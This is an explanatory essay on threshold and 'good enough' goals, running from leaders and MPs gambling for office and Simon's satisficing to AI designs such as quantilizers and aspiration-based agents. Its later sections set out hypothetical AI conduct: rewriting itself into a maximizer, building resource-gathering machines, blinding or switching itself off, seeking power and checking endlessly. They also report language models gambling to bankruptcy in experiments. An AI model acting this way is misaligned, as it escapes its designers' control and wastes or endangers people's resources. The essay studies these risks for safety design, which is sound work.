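Wars are also rare. Goemans had 10,938 yearly observations of leaders, but his estimates were still too imprecise to show whether victory in war protects leaders from coups. With so few wars, it is also hard to detect gambling by a small group of leaders, as it is with the few distressed banks that might gamble.

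Researchers also can't see the alternatives a leader rejected. They would need to know what peace terms were available, how likely the leader thought victory to be, and what the leader expected to happen after leaving office. Other governments may avoid quarrels with an insecure leader, or offer concessions, because they expect the leader to gamble on war. The leaders with the strongest reason to fight would then have fewer opportunities to do so, and the data would show little connection between insecurity and war.

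### A leaked vote in Germany

Individual choices are easier to see in a leadership contest, though the stakes are much lower than in war. In April 2021, Germany's two allied centre-right parties, the CDU and the smaller CSU, had to choose a joint candidate for chancellor. The CDU's board backed the party's chairman, Armin Laschet, but 70 of the CDU's 200 MPs signed a confidential letter opposing the board. Observers took the letter as support for the CSU's chairman, Markus Söder.

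*Gambling for Re-election* (Langtry, Potrafke and colleagues, 2024) takes the names from a newspaper that obtained the letter. The MPs expected their choice to stay secret, so they had little reason to sign just to impress voters. The paper compares the choices of 195 MPs with forecasts, made a few days earlier, of each one's chance of winning their constituency.

Langtry and colleagues treat Söder as the riskier candidate. He was ahead in the polls, but earlier CSU candidates had lost national elections after a promising start, he had a reputation for changing his positions, and choosing him could have split the CDU months before the election.

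In their model, an MP's payoff from the election depends only on whether the MP wins the seat, not on the margin. Suppose an MP needs a swing of at least 3 points towards the party to win. A safe leader brings a swing anywhere from −4 to +4, with every value equally likely, so the MP wins 12.5% of the time. A riskier leader brings a swing anywhere from −9 to +7, again with every value equally likely. The party does a point worse on average, but the MP's chance of winning rises to 25%. An MP who would still win after a swing of up to 3 points against the party would prefer the safe leader, because the chance of winning is 87.5% with the safe leader and 62.5% with the riskier one.

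An MP whose chance of re-election was 10 percentage points lower was 2.9 points more likely to sign. This estimate controls for characteristics of the MPs and their constituencies, but it is imprecise, with a 95% range from roughly 6 points more likely to slightly less likely. Predicting each MP's chances from the CDU's local vote in 1990 instead raised the effect to about 10.6 points, which was statistically significant. That method assumes that the party's past local strength affected the decision to sign only through the chance of re-election, but MPs from old strongholds may also be more loyal to the party leadership.

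The 42 MPs who weren't standing again should be a useful check, since they had no seat to save. Langtry and colleagues found no significant effect among them and conclude that only MPs seeking re-election gambled. But the estimated effect for the 42 was about 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

A bigger problem is that Söder was more popular than Laschet. An MP in a marginal seat had more to gain from a popular leader than one in a safe seat, and so had more reason to defy the party board even if the two candidates were equally risky. Langtry and colleagues checked whether MPs were simply following their constituents' opinions of Söder. The results didn't change, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. A contest in which the riskier candidate was less popular would be a better test. The study is fairly good evidence that threatened MPs chose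 the leader they thought could save their seats, and weaker evidence that they wanted risk.

### Other reasons to keep fighting

The theory doesn't explain why secure leaders start wars, or why most insecure leaders stay at peace. Leaders' motives are also hard to identify in the cases that seem to fit the theory best. A leader who keeps fighting may expect to win, may think the enemy's terms would ruin the country, or may find the loss too painful to accept, as people did in the experiments on breaking even.

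Changing the leader can help separate these motives. *Peace at What Price?* finds that leaders who can credibly be linked to the decision to enter a war are more likely than other leaders to be punished at home if they fail to win it. Suppose that in the worked example, a successor who settles has a 0.5 chance of keeping office instead of 0.1. The successor would then make peace, even though the military position hadn't changed. A successor who thought the enemy's terms would ruin the country would fight on. But a new leader may find it easier to accept a loss that somebody else caused, so peace after a change of leader doesn't prove that the old one was fighting to stay in office.

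## Satisficing compared with maximizing the chance of success

A leader who cares only about staying in office tries to maximize the chance of a result good enough to keep the job. A satisficer, as the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon used the word, instead searches until an acceptable option turns up and then stops. A satisficer would refuse many of the gambles that a probability maximizer takes.

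### Search, then stop

Standard economic theory assumes that people know all their options, can work out the consequences of each and can rank them. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argued that there was no evidence that people do, or can, make these calculations in any complicated choice. He suggested that they often set an aspiration level instead, examine options one at a time, and take the first that meets it.

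Simon's main example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. One objection is that a rational seller should care about the difference between $16,000 and $25,000. But if offers come one at a time and the seller must answer each before seeing the next, the seller never has a full list of offers to rank.

Chess players save effort in the same way by looking for a good move instead of the best one. Simon estimated that there are about 10^24 possible sequences of sixteen moves in the middle of a game. By searching only for clearly winning positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 of these sequences in each of two test positions.

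Satisficing also works when the qualities of an option have no common scale. A person comparing jobs can set minimums for salary, climate and prestige, and accept a job that meets all three, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

The aspiration level rises when the searcher finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they are hard to find. A searcher who finds none can also widen the search, and Simon expected persistent people to do this more and lower their standards less.

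Simon followed this with a 1956 paper on the environment in which agents choose. In *Models of Environment*, Miłkowski (2016) counts the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory. If one option in ten is good enough, a searcher who examines options at random will need about ten tries. If one in a thousand is good enough, the searcher will need about a thousand and may run out of time or money first.

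### What the searcher does about risk

Simon suggested giving every satisfactory outcome a value of 1 and every other outcome a value of 0. This is a threshold payoff, and an agent that maximized the expected value of this payoff would maximize its chance of a satisfactory outcome. Simon's searcher instead looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, so it needs no probabilities.

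Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, make a similar distinction. A satisficer picks the first action that meets the target, while an optimizing agent with a target picks the action most likely to meet it.

If every option has a certain outcome, an observer can't tell a satisficer from an agent that maximizes its chance of success. Any price above $15,000 is sure to succeed, so the maximizer has no reason to prefer one to another and may as well take the first. The difference shows when no option is sure to succeed.

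### Four rules and three options

People also use "satisficing" for two other rules, including in proposals for AI systems. An expected-value satisficer, like Stuart Armstrong's agent, accepts any option whose average outcome reaches the target. A capped maximizer counts every outcome above the target as equal to the target, then picks the option with the highest average.

Suppose the target is 100 and there are three options:

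- A gives a sure 99.
- B gives 100 with a probability of 0.6, and otherwise −1,000.
- C gives 10,000 with a probability of 0.05, and otherwise 0.

| Rule | What the agent looks at | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability maximizer | chance of at least 100 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.05 | B |
| Expected-value satisficer | average outcome | 99 | −340 | 500 | C |
| Capped maximizer | average, counting nothing above 100 | 99 | −340 | 5 | A |
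| Simon's searcher | worst possible outcome | 99 | −1,000 | 0 | none at 100, A at 99 |

The probability maximizer turns down A, a sure 99, for an option that loses 340 on average. If the target were 99 instead of 100, it would take A. Lowering the target by one unit therefore raises its average result by 439.

The expected-value satisficer accepts C, although C fails 19 times out of 20. Because C is its only acceptable option, it chooses as an ordinary maximizer of expected value would. If a sure 101 were also available, the satisficer would have no reason to prefer the sure 101 to C, while agents following the other three rules would all take the sure 101.

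The capped maximizer takes A because missing the target by 1 lowers its score by only 1. It would still accept some bets that could end in nothing. For example, it would choose a 99.5% chance of 100 and a 0.5% chance of 0 over A, because that bet averages 99.5. Maximizing a capped average is the same as minimizing the average shortfall, and Krabichler and Wunsch's investor with that aim, who could buy shares that earned more than the bank, ended up with either the target or nothing. At a roulette table, where every bet loses on average, a capped maximizer with 20 dollars and a target of 40 would keep the 20, while a probability maximizer would stake it all.

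Simon's searcher rejects all three options at first. It can then look for a fourth option, or lower its aspiration and take A once the aspiration falls to 99. Simon saw people look for other options when he gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could calculate. They disliked that choice and tried to invent safer ones that the problem didn't allow. He called this evidence crude and reported no numbers.

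Nearly every real option has some small chance of a terrible outcome, so a searcher who took the rule literally would accept almost nothing. In practice the searcher must ignore remote possibilities, perhaps by accepting any option with at least a 95% chance of being satisfactory. None of A, B and C meets that standard at a target of 100. The searcher takes A if it then lowers the target to 99, but B if it instead lowers the required chance to 60%. So a satisficer can make the same losing gamble as a probability maximizer, depending on which standard it relaxes.

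### Expected utility as the chance of beating a target

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996) showed in *Expected Utility Without Utility* that an ordinary expected-utility maximizer can also be described as maximizing the probability of reaching a target, if the target is uncertain.

Take an agent whose utility U rises with money between a worst and a best outcome. Utility has no natural units, so we can rescale it to run from 0 at the worst outcome to 1 at the best. A rising curve from 0 to 1 can also describe a random target T, with U(x) as the probability that T is no higher than x. If T is independent of the gamble X, then

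average of U(X) = P(X ≥ T).

The left side is the gamble's expected utility, and the right side is its chance of meeting the target. Bordley and LiCalzi extended the result to agents who form their own probability estimates. They proved that if an agent's choices satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms, a standard set of conditions for rational choice, nobody can tell from those choices whether the agent is maximizing expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target.

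The table applies this to the earlier choice between a sure 95 and an even chance of 70 or 110.

| The agent's belief about the target | Chance that the sure 95 meets it | Chance that the gamble meets it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 0% | 50% | gamble |
| Bell curve around 100, standard deviation 5 | 16% | 49% | gamble |
| Bell curve around 100, standard deviation 50 | 46% | 43% | sure 95 |
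| Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200 | 47.5% | 45% | sure 95 |

The agent in the last row maximizes expected value, because its chances of success are the expected values, 95 and 90, each divided by 200. An agent who thinks low targets are more likely than high ones has a concave utility curve, and so avoids risk. If the agent's probabilities for the target form a bell curve centred on its current wealth, its utility curve is S-shaped, like the one in prospect theory.

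Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest several things the target could stand for, such as a line between survival and ruin whose position the agent doesn't know, or the result the agent considers fair, but they admit that none fully convinces them.

### Is everyone then a hidden maximizer?

If we can describe any such agent as maximizing a chance of success, then describing an agent with a "good enough" goal that way tells us little. The description fits a cautious person who buys home insurance as well as it fits a gambler who stakes their home on a bet.

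Whether an agent gambles depends on the shape of its objective. When the agent knows the target exactly, its chance of success jumps from zero to one at that point, and it will give up a great deal to get there. When the target could lie almost anywhere, each extra unit raises the chance of success slightly, and the agent has no particular reason to gamble at any point. In the table, the agent switches from the gamble to the sure 95 when the standard deviation of its target is between 16 and 17. The warning about threshold goals therefore applies to goals with a sharp cutoff.

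The translation works only if utility is bounded and the target is independent of the agent's options. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, treat expected utility as the special case in which that independence holds. The independence fails for fund managers who have to beat a market index, because the index moves with the shares they hold. Suppose the index will rise or fall by 10% with equal chance. A fund that always earns one point more than the index ends at +11% or −9% and always beats it. Another fund also ends at +11% or −9% with equal chance, but independently of the index, and beats it only 75% of the time. A manager paid for beating the index would prefer the first fund, even though the two funds' returns have the same expected utility.

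The translation applies only to agents that can rank every gamble, so it also doesn't cover Simon's searcher, which hasn't ranked A, B and C when it finds them all unsatisfactory.

### Agents that care about the target and the amount

Most people probably care both about reaching a target and about how much they gain or lose. Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), in *Aspiration level, probability of success and failure, and expected utility*, model this by adding the chances of success and failure to expected utility. They show that this is equivalent to expected utility with a jump in the utility curve at the target.

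For example, suppose an agent values each unit of money at 1 and reaching 100 at an extra J. The sure 95 is worth 95 to it, and the even chance of 70 or 110 is worth 90 + 0.5J, so it gambles if J is more than 10. It would prefer B to A only if J were more than about 732. J therefore limits how much the agent will give up for a better chance of reaching 100, whereas a pure threshold payoff sets no such limit.

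In *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure*, Alaoui and Penta (2022) distinguish two attitudes that could make someone gamble around a threshold. A person with failure avoidance will take some risks to escape a given failure even if the success on offer is tiny. A person with success attachment will take some risks to gain a given success even if the failure they would otherwise suffer is tiny. They prove that one person can have both attitudes only if the utility curve jumps at the threshold. The curve in prospect theory bends sharply at the reference point but doesn't jump, and it produces only failure avoidance.

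A jump should be easy to detect, because moving an outcome slightly across the aspiration level should change people's choices abruptly. *No aspiration to win?* (2015) reports two experiments that tested for a jump at zero, which researchers often assume is the aspiration level. They found no support for one, with either simple or complex lotteries. This is evidence against treating a wish to break even as a pure threshold, but it doesn't rule out aspirations at other levels, such as a sales target or the cost of an operation.

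### When the odds are unknown

Robust satisficing, a rule associated with the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, is for people who have estimates but don't trust them enough to attach probabilities. They pick the option that would still meet the target under the largest errors in those estimates.

Suppose the target is 100. One project has an estimated return of 120, with a typical error of 40. Another has an estimated return of 110, with a typical error of 5. The riskier project still meets the target if its return falls short of the estimate by up to 20, which is half its typical error. The safer project can fall short by up to 10, which is twice its typical error. A robust satisficer therefore chooses the safer project, though its estimated return is lower.

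If the errors followed bell curves with standard deviations of 40 and 5, the chances of success would be 69% and 98%, so a probability maximizer would make the same choice. The choices differ when both estimates fall short of the target, for example if they are 80 and 95 with the same typical errors. Neither project would meet the target even if its estimate were exactly right, so the robust satisficer has no reason to choose either and must revise the target or look for something else. The probability maximizer takes the project estimated at 80, because its larger error gives it a 31% chance of reaching 100, against 16% for the other.

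### Satisficing as optimizing with search costs

A common objection to Simon's theory is that satisficing is just optimizing by someone who counts the cost of searching. George Stigler gave the best-known version in 1961, with the example of buying a used car. A buyer should keep visiting dealers until the expected saving from one more visit is no greater than its cost, at which point stopping at a good enough car is the best choice.

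Simon had worked out a similar result in the appendix to his 1955 paper. A seller who knows the odds of each offer should accept today's offer only if it is at least the average price they would get by refusing it and choosing well afterwards. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller must sell by the third day.

1. On day three the seller takes any offer, which averages $15,000.
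2. On day two the seller should therefore refuse anything below $15,000. Half the offers are above that and average $17,500, so waiting until day two is worth $16,250 on average.
3. On day one the seller should refuse anything below $16,250.

The best acceptance price falls as the deadline approaches, so this seller looks much like a satisficer who lowers their aspiration level after a disappointing search.

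Simon replied, and repeated in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), that people seldom know enough to do this. A seller needs almost complete information about future offers to set the best price, but none to follow an aspiration level. Real sellers start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. Working out how much search is worthwhile also takes a lot of calculation, so an optimizer would have to decide how long to spend on that too.

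Often there is no common scale on which to compare costs and benefits. In Milwaukee in the mid-1930s, Simon studied playgrounds that the school board and the city's public works department managed together. Their officials constantly disagreed about how much to spend on maintenance and how much on supervising play. They couldn't use the standard textbook method of comparing what an extra dollar achieved in each use, because nobody could measure that and the officials didn't agree on what a playground was for.

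Simon conceded that in the long run, adjusting aspirations might lead to the same choices as optimizing with search costs. The theories still differ in the short run. If a seller learns that offers will be higher next month, an optimizer raises the acceptance price immediately, while Simon's seller raises it only after seeing higher offers. Simon's account of how people choose seems right, but economists can still use optimal search as a good approximation when people have plenty of experience.

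Even if the objection succeeded, it would not turn a satisficer into a probability maximizer. The optimal seller maximizes the average price, not the chance of reaching any particular one, and refuses an offer only when waiting is worth more on average. This seller does benefit from more varied offers. If offers ranged from $5,000 to $25,000, with the same average as before, the expected sale price would rise from about $16,950 to about $18,900. But the seller gains because they can refuse low offers after seeing them, whereas an agent that takes option B has to accept the −1,000 if it comes.

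### How high to aim

A satisficer that can't calculate the best aspiration level would still benefit from knowing roughly where it lies. Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess (2025), in *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life*, model an agent that receives a random reward in each period and tries to collect the largest total. If a reward reaches a fixed threshold, the agent receives that same reward in every remaining period, and otherwise it tries again.

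With two periods, the agent should keep any reward above the average, because trying again would yield the average in expectation. With more periods, the agent can collect a high reward for longer, so it is worth holding out for one. Landgren and colleagues prove that the best threshold rises with the length of the search but is always finite. When rewards follow a bell curve and the search lasts 100 periods, the best threshold is about 1.6 standard deviations above the average.

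Setting the threshold too high reduces rewards more than setting it too low by the same amount. On the same assumptions, the best threshold yields about 1.66 standard deviations above the average per period. Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation reduces this to 1.17, while raising it by one reduces it to 0.58, because 63% of searches then fail. Someone unsure where the best threshold lies should therefore aim a little low, unless they can learn about the available rewards as they search.

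In this model, ambition is different from a taste for risk. Economic growth in rich countries is usually close to normal, with occasional deep recessions. Those recessions make risky policies damaging, but they also pull down the average, so a government should not be satisfied with average growth in an ordinary year. Among new businesses, a few enormous successes pull the average up, so taking risks may be worthwhile for an entrepreneur. The best threshold is still above the average, but closer to it than it would be with a bell curve.

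The threshold in the main model is fixed, whereas Simon's aspiration level can change. Landgren and colleagues also simulated agents that judged the available rewards only by peers who were doing better than they were. Those that aimed above these peers' average were never satisfied and kept searching until time ran out. On average, an agent that never settles earns no more than one that keeps the first reward it gets.

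## Threshold goals for AI systems

An AI system with a "good enough" target could cause trouble before and after it reaches the target. While it is short of the target, it may take extreme gambles, as insolvent thrifts and Nick Leeson did. Once it has probably reached the target, it may keep spending resources to become more certain that it has.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) illustrates the second worry with a system whose goal is to make a million paperclips. Even after making them, a system that reasons sensibly about probability is never completely certain that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted, or its cameras or memory may be faulty. It can always raise its chance of success slightly by counting again, or by building better instruments and more computers to check the count, and the goal gives it no reason to stop.

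Such a system behaves in an extreme way without gambling, since each check makes the result less variable. Penalizing risk-taking might discourage gambling, but it would give the system another reason to check.

### When checking stops

Suppose a system is 99% sure that it has met its goal, and that each check finds and repairs half of the remaining possible faults. The table shows how much each check is worth, as a share of the goal's value.

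| Check | Doubt before | Doubt after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Second | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Third | 0.25% | 0.125% | 0.125% |
| Fourth | 0.125% | 0.0625% | 0.0625% |

If each check has a downside worth 0.1% of the goal's value, the system stops after three, because a fourth would add less than that. If checks have no downside, it never stops, because every check adds some value.

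Even a tiny penalty for each check would eventually make the system stop checking. If the penalty were a billionth of the goal's value, the system would stop after 23 checks. But using electricity, land or people's time doesn't lower a pure probability maximizer's score unless it makes failure more likely. Designers would have to add penalties for using these resources, and a system penalized for using electricity may find a way to check that uses a resource with no penalty.

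Checking should still be easier to prevent than gambling, because all the possible checks together add no more than 1% of the goal's value. A one-off penalty of that size for starting to check would prevent them. The same penalty would hardly affect a system that is almost certain to fail, since a gamble might gain it most of the goal's value.

A deadline also ends the checking, because checking is useful only while the system can still fix what it finds. But a deadline makes large gambles more attractive to a system that is behind, so a designer who sets one to stop the checking may make the gambling worse.

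### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

Stuart Armstrong's expected-value satisficer would stop without any charge. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, his example is a system with a target of nine paperclips on average. It is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9, and has no need to make more or to recount them. Armstrong argued that this safety is fragile, because the system has no reason not to turn itself into a maximizer. The argument has four steps:

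1. The satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches its target.
2. A maximizer with the same utility function would achieve at least as much expected utility as a satisficer in the same position.
3. If the satisficer has a plan that reaches the target, it could also reach the target by becoming a maximizer.
4. For a system that can improve itself, becoming a maximizer may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan.

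He concluded that unless designers find very good rules against this, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

Some commenters objected to the definition in the first step. Under that definition, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips would accept a 10^−100 chance of making 10^101, because the expected number is ten. One commenter proposed counting no paperclips above nine, so that the system would reject this gamble and make nine. Armstrong replied to proposals of this kind that such a system is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function.

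The second step is true if the maximizer's calculations are right and nobody treats it differently for being a maximizer. Armstrong allowed for exceptions to the second condition. A commenter suggested that a satisficer might make modest demands because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition, but a maximizer would also make modest demands if those worked best. Errors in the maximizer's calculations seem more important in practice. A real maximizer works from estimates, and the plan it rates highest is often one it has overrated. A satisficer that knew this might expect to do worse by becoming a maximizer.

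The third step shows only that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to the satisficer. A commenter asked why a satisficer would change if it expected to reach its target anyway. The reply was that staying the same might not be enough, since a satisficer that was content to do nothing would never get anything done. This reply shows that the system has to do something, but many plans other than becoming a maximizer would also be enough.

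### The game show

Another commenter described a case in which a satisficer would find becoming a maximizer preferable, not just acceptable. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she gets ten if she refuses.

Sally knows that if she wins the toss she will accept nine, because nine meets her target. Her average before the toss is therefore 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would hold out for ten after winning, and so would average 9. Sally can reach her target by rewriting herself as a maximizer before the toss.

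Armstrong added the example to his post. It shows that a satisficer that judges one move at a time can have a reason to change itself. But Sally doesn't need to become a general maximizer, because a binding promise to refuse the first offer would also raise her average to 9. Commenters also pointed out that a satisficer that chose a whole strategy in advance would refuse the nine without changing itself. It would act like a maximizer here only because no other strategy reaches the target. With a target of 8.5, it could take either offer.

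### Armstrong's later versions

GreaterWrong's *Satisficer* index lists four posts that Armstrong wrote in March and April 2015. By then he thought the real problem was that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. Suppose a system can reach its target by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could simply press the button, or it could turn itself into a maximizer of paperclips or something else, as long as the button still gets pressed. It could also send out another machine to turn the universe into cream cheese, then press the button. All of these plans meet the target, and the goal gives the system no reason to choose the harmless one.

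This version is more convincing because it doesn't assume that becoming a maximizer is easy or attractive. Unlike a maximizer, which rarely faces an exact tie between plans, a satisficer faces ties all the time, so the satisficer's safety depends on which acceptable plan it happens to find first.

Forbidding the system to rewrite itself wouldn't solve the problem. One commenter on the 2011 post thought the greater danger was that a satisficer would build a separate machine to gather resources, which might keep going after the satisficer had met its target. If the system were instead required to keep its expected utility above the target forever, it could blind itself or switch itself off once it got there, so that no bad news could lower its estimate.

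Choosing at random among acceptable plans doesn't make a system neutral either. Suppose switching off leads to one outcome and staying on leads to any of three others. Two of the four outcomes are good enough, and every pair is equally likely to be the good one. A system that picks at random between the two good outcomes switches off only a quarter of the time, because three of the four possible outcomes require staying on. Alex Turner's *Satisficers Tend To Seek Power* (2021) argues more generally that the tendency to keep options open doesn't depend on maximizing.

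In 2017 Armstrong described agents that want their expected utility to be neither too low nor too high, and so generally have no reason to become maximizers. For example, an agent might want its average number of paperclips to be as close to nine as possible. Becoming a paperclip maximizer would usually overshoot that target, so this agent has a reason to avoid it that an ordinary satisficer lacks.

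### Capped utility

A designer can also let a system maximize but cap what it can gain. A system capped at nine paperclips gains nothing from a tenth, but it still gains from being more certain that it has nine. If there is a 1% chance that it miscounted, its expected score is slightly below nine, and another check will raise it. It will therefore keep checking unless checking has some downside for it. Making a few spare paperclips would also protect against a miscount and might be harmless, but the same reasoning favors guarding the paperclips against theft or accidents. A cap therefore removes the appeal of huge prizes without limiting how much the system does to secure a small one.

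### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) limits how hard a system searches instead of how much it can gain. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted source of behaviour, such as a person doing the same job. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked actions that make up a fraction q of the total probability, and draws one of them at random. It copies the person when q is 100% and approaches a maximizer as q shrinks towards zero.

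Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q. The expected cost therefore satisfies

quantilizer's expected cost ≤ (1/q) × base distribution's expected cost.

This holds for any cost that is never negative, including one the designers never thought of. If a person would do something disastrous once in a million times and q is 1%, the quantilizer would do it at most once in 10,000 times, while a maximizer would do it every time if it ranked highest. Taylor also showed that no rule that meets this bound for every possible cost achieves higher expected utility.

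Quantilizers should rarely recheck a result endlessly, because people rarely do. The bound is much less reassuring about gambling, because people who are behind do sometimes gamble. Suppose 2% of traders who are short of a target near the deadline make a ruinous bet, and those bets offer the best chance of reaching it. A quantilizer based on these traders would make such a bet one time in five with q at 10%, and every time with q at 1%. Both results satisfy the bound, so it gives no real protection here.

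The bound also weakens if the system applies the rule separately at each step. Suppose a disaster requires five unusual actions in a row, and a person would take each one once in a thousand times. A person would do all five once in 10^15 attempts. With q at 1%, each step could become a hundred times as likely, so the quantilizer might do all five once in 100,000 attempts. Applying the rule once to whole plans would keep the risk to at most one in 10^13, but the system would then need a base distribution over whole plans.

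Someone asked in 2023, in a question listed on GreaterWrong, why quantilizers don't also cut off the top of the distribution. The highest-ranked actions are the most likely to exploit a mistake in the utility function. With q at 1%, leaving out the top 0.1% would raise the bound only from 100 times to about 111 times. But cutting off the top helps only if the dangerous actions are concentrated there. In the trader example it would not help, because the reckless bets fill the top 2%.

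### Aiming for an average

In a 2024 paper on non-maximizing policies, Jobst Heitzig and colleagues design agents that aim to keep average totals within an acceptable range instead of maximizing them. If the decision problem is finite and never returns to an earlier state, their algorithm guarantees that the averages fall within that range.

The difficulty is turning a target for the whole task into a target for each step. In a method Clément Dumas and Heitzig described in 2023, the system calculates the lowest and highest averages it could achieve from its current position and finds where the target lies between them. After each step, it sets the new target at the same relative point in the new range.

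Sally's game show illustrates this. Before the toss, her possible averages run from 8.5 to 9, so with a target of 8.75 she is aiming for the midpoint. If she wins the toss, her possible averages run from 9 to 10, so she now aims for the new midpoint, 9.5, by choosing between the two prizes with equal probability. Her overall average is then 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9.5 = 8.75, which matches her target. With a target of 9, she would aim for the top of each range and refuse the first offer, and she would not need to rewrite herself.

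A system like this has no reason to check endlessly, because extra certainty would push its average above the target. But options with the same average can carry different risks. A sure nine paperclips and a 10% chance of ninety both average nine, so the system needs further rules to choose between them. Heitzig and colleagues propose safety criteria for this, which steer the system towards more conservative behaviour, but these are rules of thumb and come with no guarantee.

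The target also has to be achievable. If it is higher than anything the system can reach, the system gets closest by reaching its maximum, so it will act like a maximizer. Finding the range of possible averages requires good estimates of the best and worst the system could do. If those estimates are wrong, the system may miss the target without detecting that it has.

### Language models that have to keep a level steady

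Current language models aren't built to any of these designs. They learn from human text and then from feedback, and users give them targets in words. Experiments are needed to find out how they treat those targets.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on simple tasks of 100 steps, running each task ten times per model. Some tasks involved homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity near a set level, as the body does with its temperature. The quantity drifted at random, the model chose how much to add at each step, and the feedback gave the model a lower reward when the quantity was too high or too low.

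Both models largely succeeded with one quantity, but with two independent quantities they often started well and then kept adding to one long after it had passed its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini's additions rose from 15 units at step 31 to 325 at step 99, when the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target and the other was only 6 below. In another trial, the model managed both quantities properly for 41 steps before one began to grow out of control.

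In another task, a model allocated ten units per step between two goods. The task had no upper limit, but each extra unit of a good was worth less than the one before, so the best strategy was to divide the units between them. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split, gradually shifted towards the first good, and put everything into it from step 11. It ended with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. A hint about the need for balance greatly improved performance, but some trials still failed.

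Pihlakas and Kuriakose interpret these failures as a return to unbounded maximization when a model is confused or under strain. But the models weren't maximizing the reward they were given, since overshooting lowered it. They also hypothesize that a model increasingly copies its own recent actions. This fits the runaway trial better, because the additions rose in steps of five with only a few interruptions, through 15, 20 and 25 to 315, 320 and 325, which looks like a model continuing a number sequence.

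The paper presents selected failures without total scores, so it shows that these failures happen but not how common they are. Both models are also small and date from 2024.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta suggest in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that the same tendency to continue a pattern might explain why language models gamble.

### Language models that gamble

Lee and colleagues also had the six models from their investment game play a slot machine. Each model started with 100 dollars and could stop at any time. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so it lost 10% on average. With a fixed bet of 10 dollars, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3% of games. When they could choose any bet from 5 to 100 dollars, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72% of games, depending on the model.

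A follow-up with the small open model LLaMA-3.1-8B shows which part of this freedom mattered.

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Average bet | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game fixes the bet at $70 | 2% | $67.8 | 1.0 |
| The model picks one bet up to $70 and keeps it | 5% | $36.6 | 1.9 |
| The model picks a new bet up to $70 each round | 85% | $30.9 | 15.9 |
| The model picks a new bet up to $100 each round | 80% | $31.1 | 15.1 |

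When the model could change its bet, it bet less each time but played much longer. It staked a total of about 490 dollars per game, compared with about 68 dollars when the game fixed the bet.

Making many moderate bets until the money runs out is close to the opposite of what a player would do in a losing game to maximize the chance of reaching a target. A player with 100 dollars who needed 300 would do best to bet everything once, which succeeds 30% of the time. A player who cared about the average outcome would not bet at all.

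In the investment game, some models aimed to get back to their starting balance after a loss. GPT-4o mini, down to 70 dollars, set itself a target of 100, and Claude 3.5 Haiku set a similar target at 66. Other goals rose with the balance, as when GPT-4o mini had 200 dollars and aimed for at least 500.

Results in the investment game also varied more across models than the average suggests. When prompted to set a goal, GPT-4o mini chose the most variable gamble 64% of the time, up from 45%, while Gemma-2-9B still chose it less than 1% of the time. Many of GPT-4o mini's replies were cut off before the final decision, so its exact percentages are unreliable, though its complete replies shifted in the same direction.

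Because the models chose their own targets, the study can't show whether they would stop gambling just above a fixed one.

### Confusion or imitation

If the models gamble because they haven't calculated that the game loses money on average, telling them so should help. Lee and colleagues did this in an added instruction, which also stated that stopping at once gives the best expected result. With bets of up to 70 dollars, bankruptcies fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 15% to 0% for Gemma-2-9B, and from 82% to 47% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The two GPT models in this test never went bankrupt with or without the instruction.

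Confusion therefore seems to explain most of the gambling by Gemini and Gemma in this test, and some of LLaMA's. Stating the odds and the payout helped much less. Among prompts with the same number of extra instructions, those that gave both had bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower. Even then, the models often didn't draw the conclusion from these numbers.

The other possibility is that models learned from human writing to chase losses. Their explanations often mention recovering losses, and in five of the six models this language became more common when the model could choose its bets. After a loss, the models raised their bets by 58% on average relative to their balance. Part of that increase is arithmetic, because the same bet is a larger share of a smaller balance. They also raised their bets by 28% after a win, so they weren't only chasing losses.

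Lee and colleagues tested whether models imitate a player they have just read about by putting an example game in the prompt, in which the player either bet cautiously or kept raising the stakes. Of the three models they accessed through APIs, only Gemini responded clearly, and only when it could choose its bets. Its bankruptcy rate was 21% after the cautious example and 52% after the example with rising stakes. The test shows that most of these models don't simply copy the player in the prompt, but it doesn't show whether they learned loss-chasing during training.

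Language models can imitate human gamblers when asked. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 different economic identities in a simulated casino, and its behaviour varied between them in ways consistent with prospect theory. But the model's stated feelings and risk scores didn't reliably explain its bets, so what it says about recovering losses is weak evidence of why it bets.

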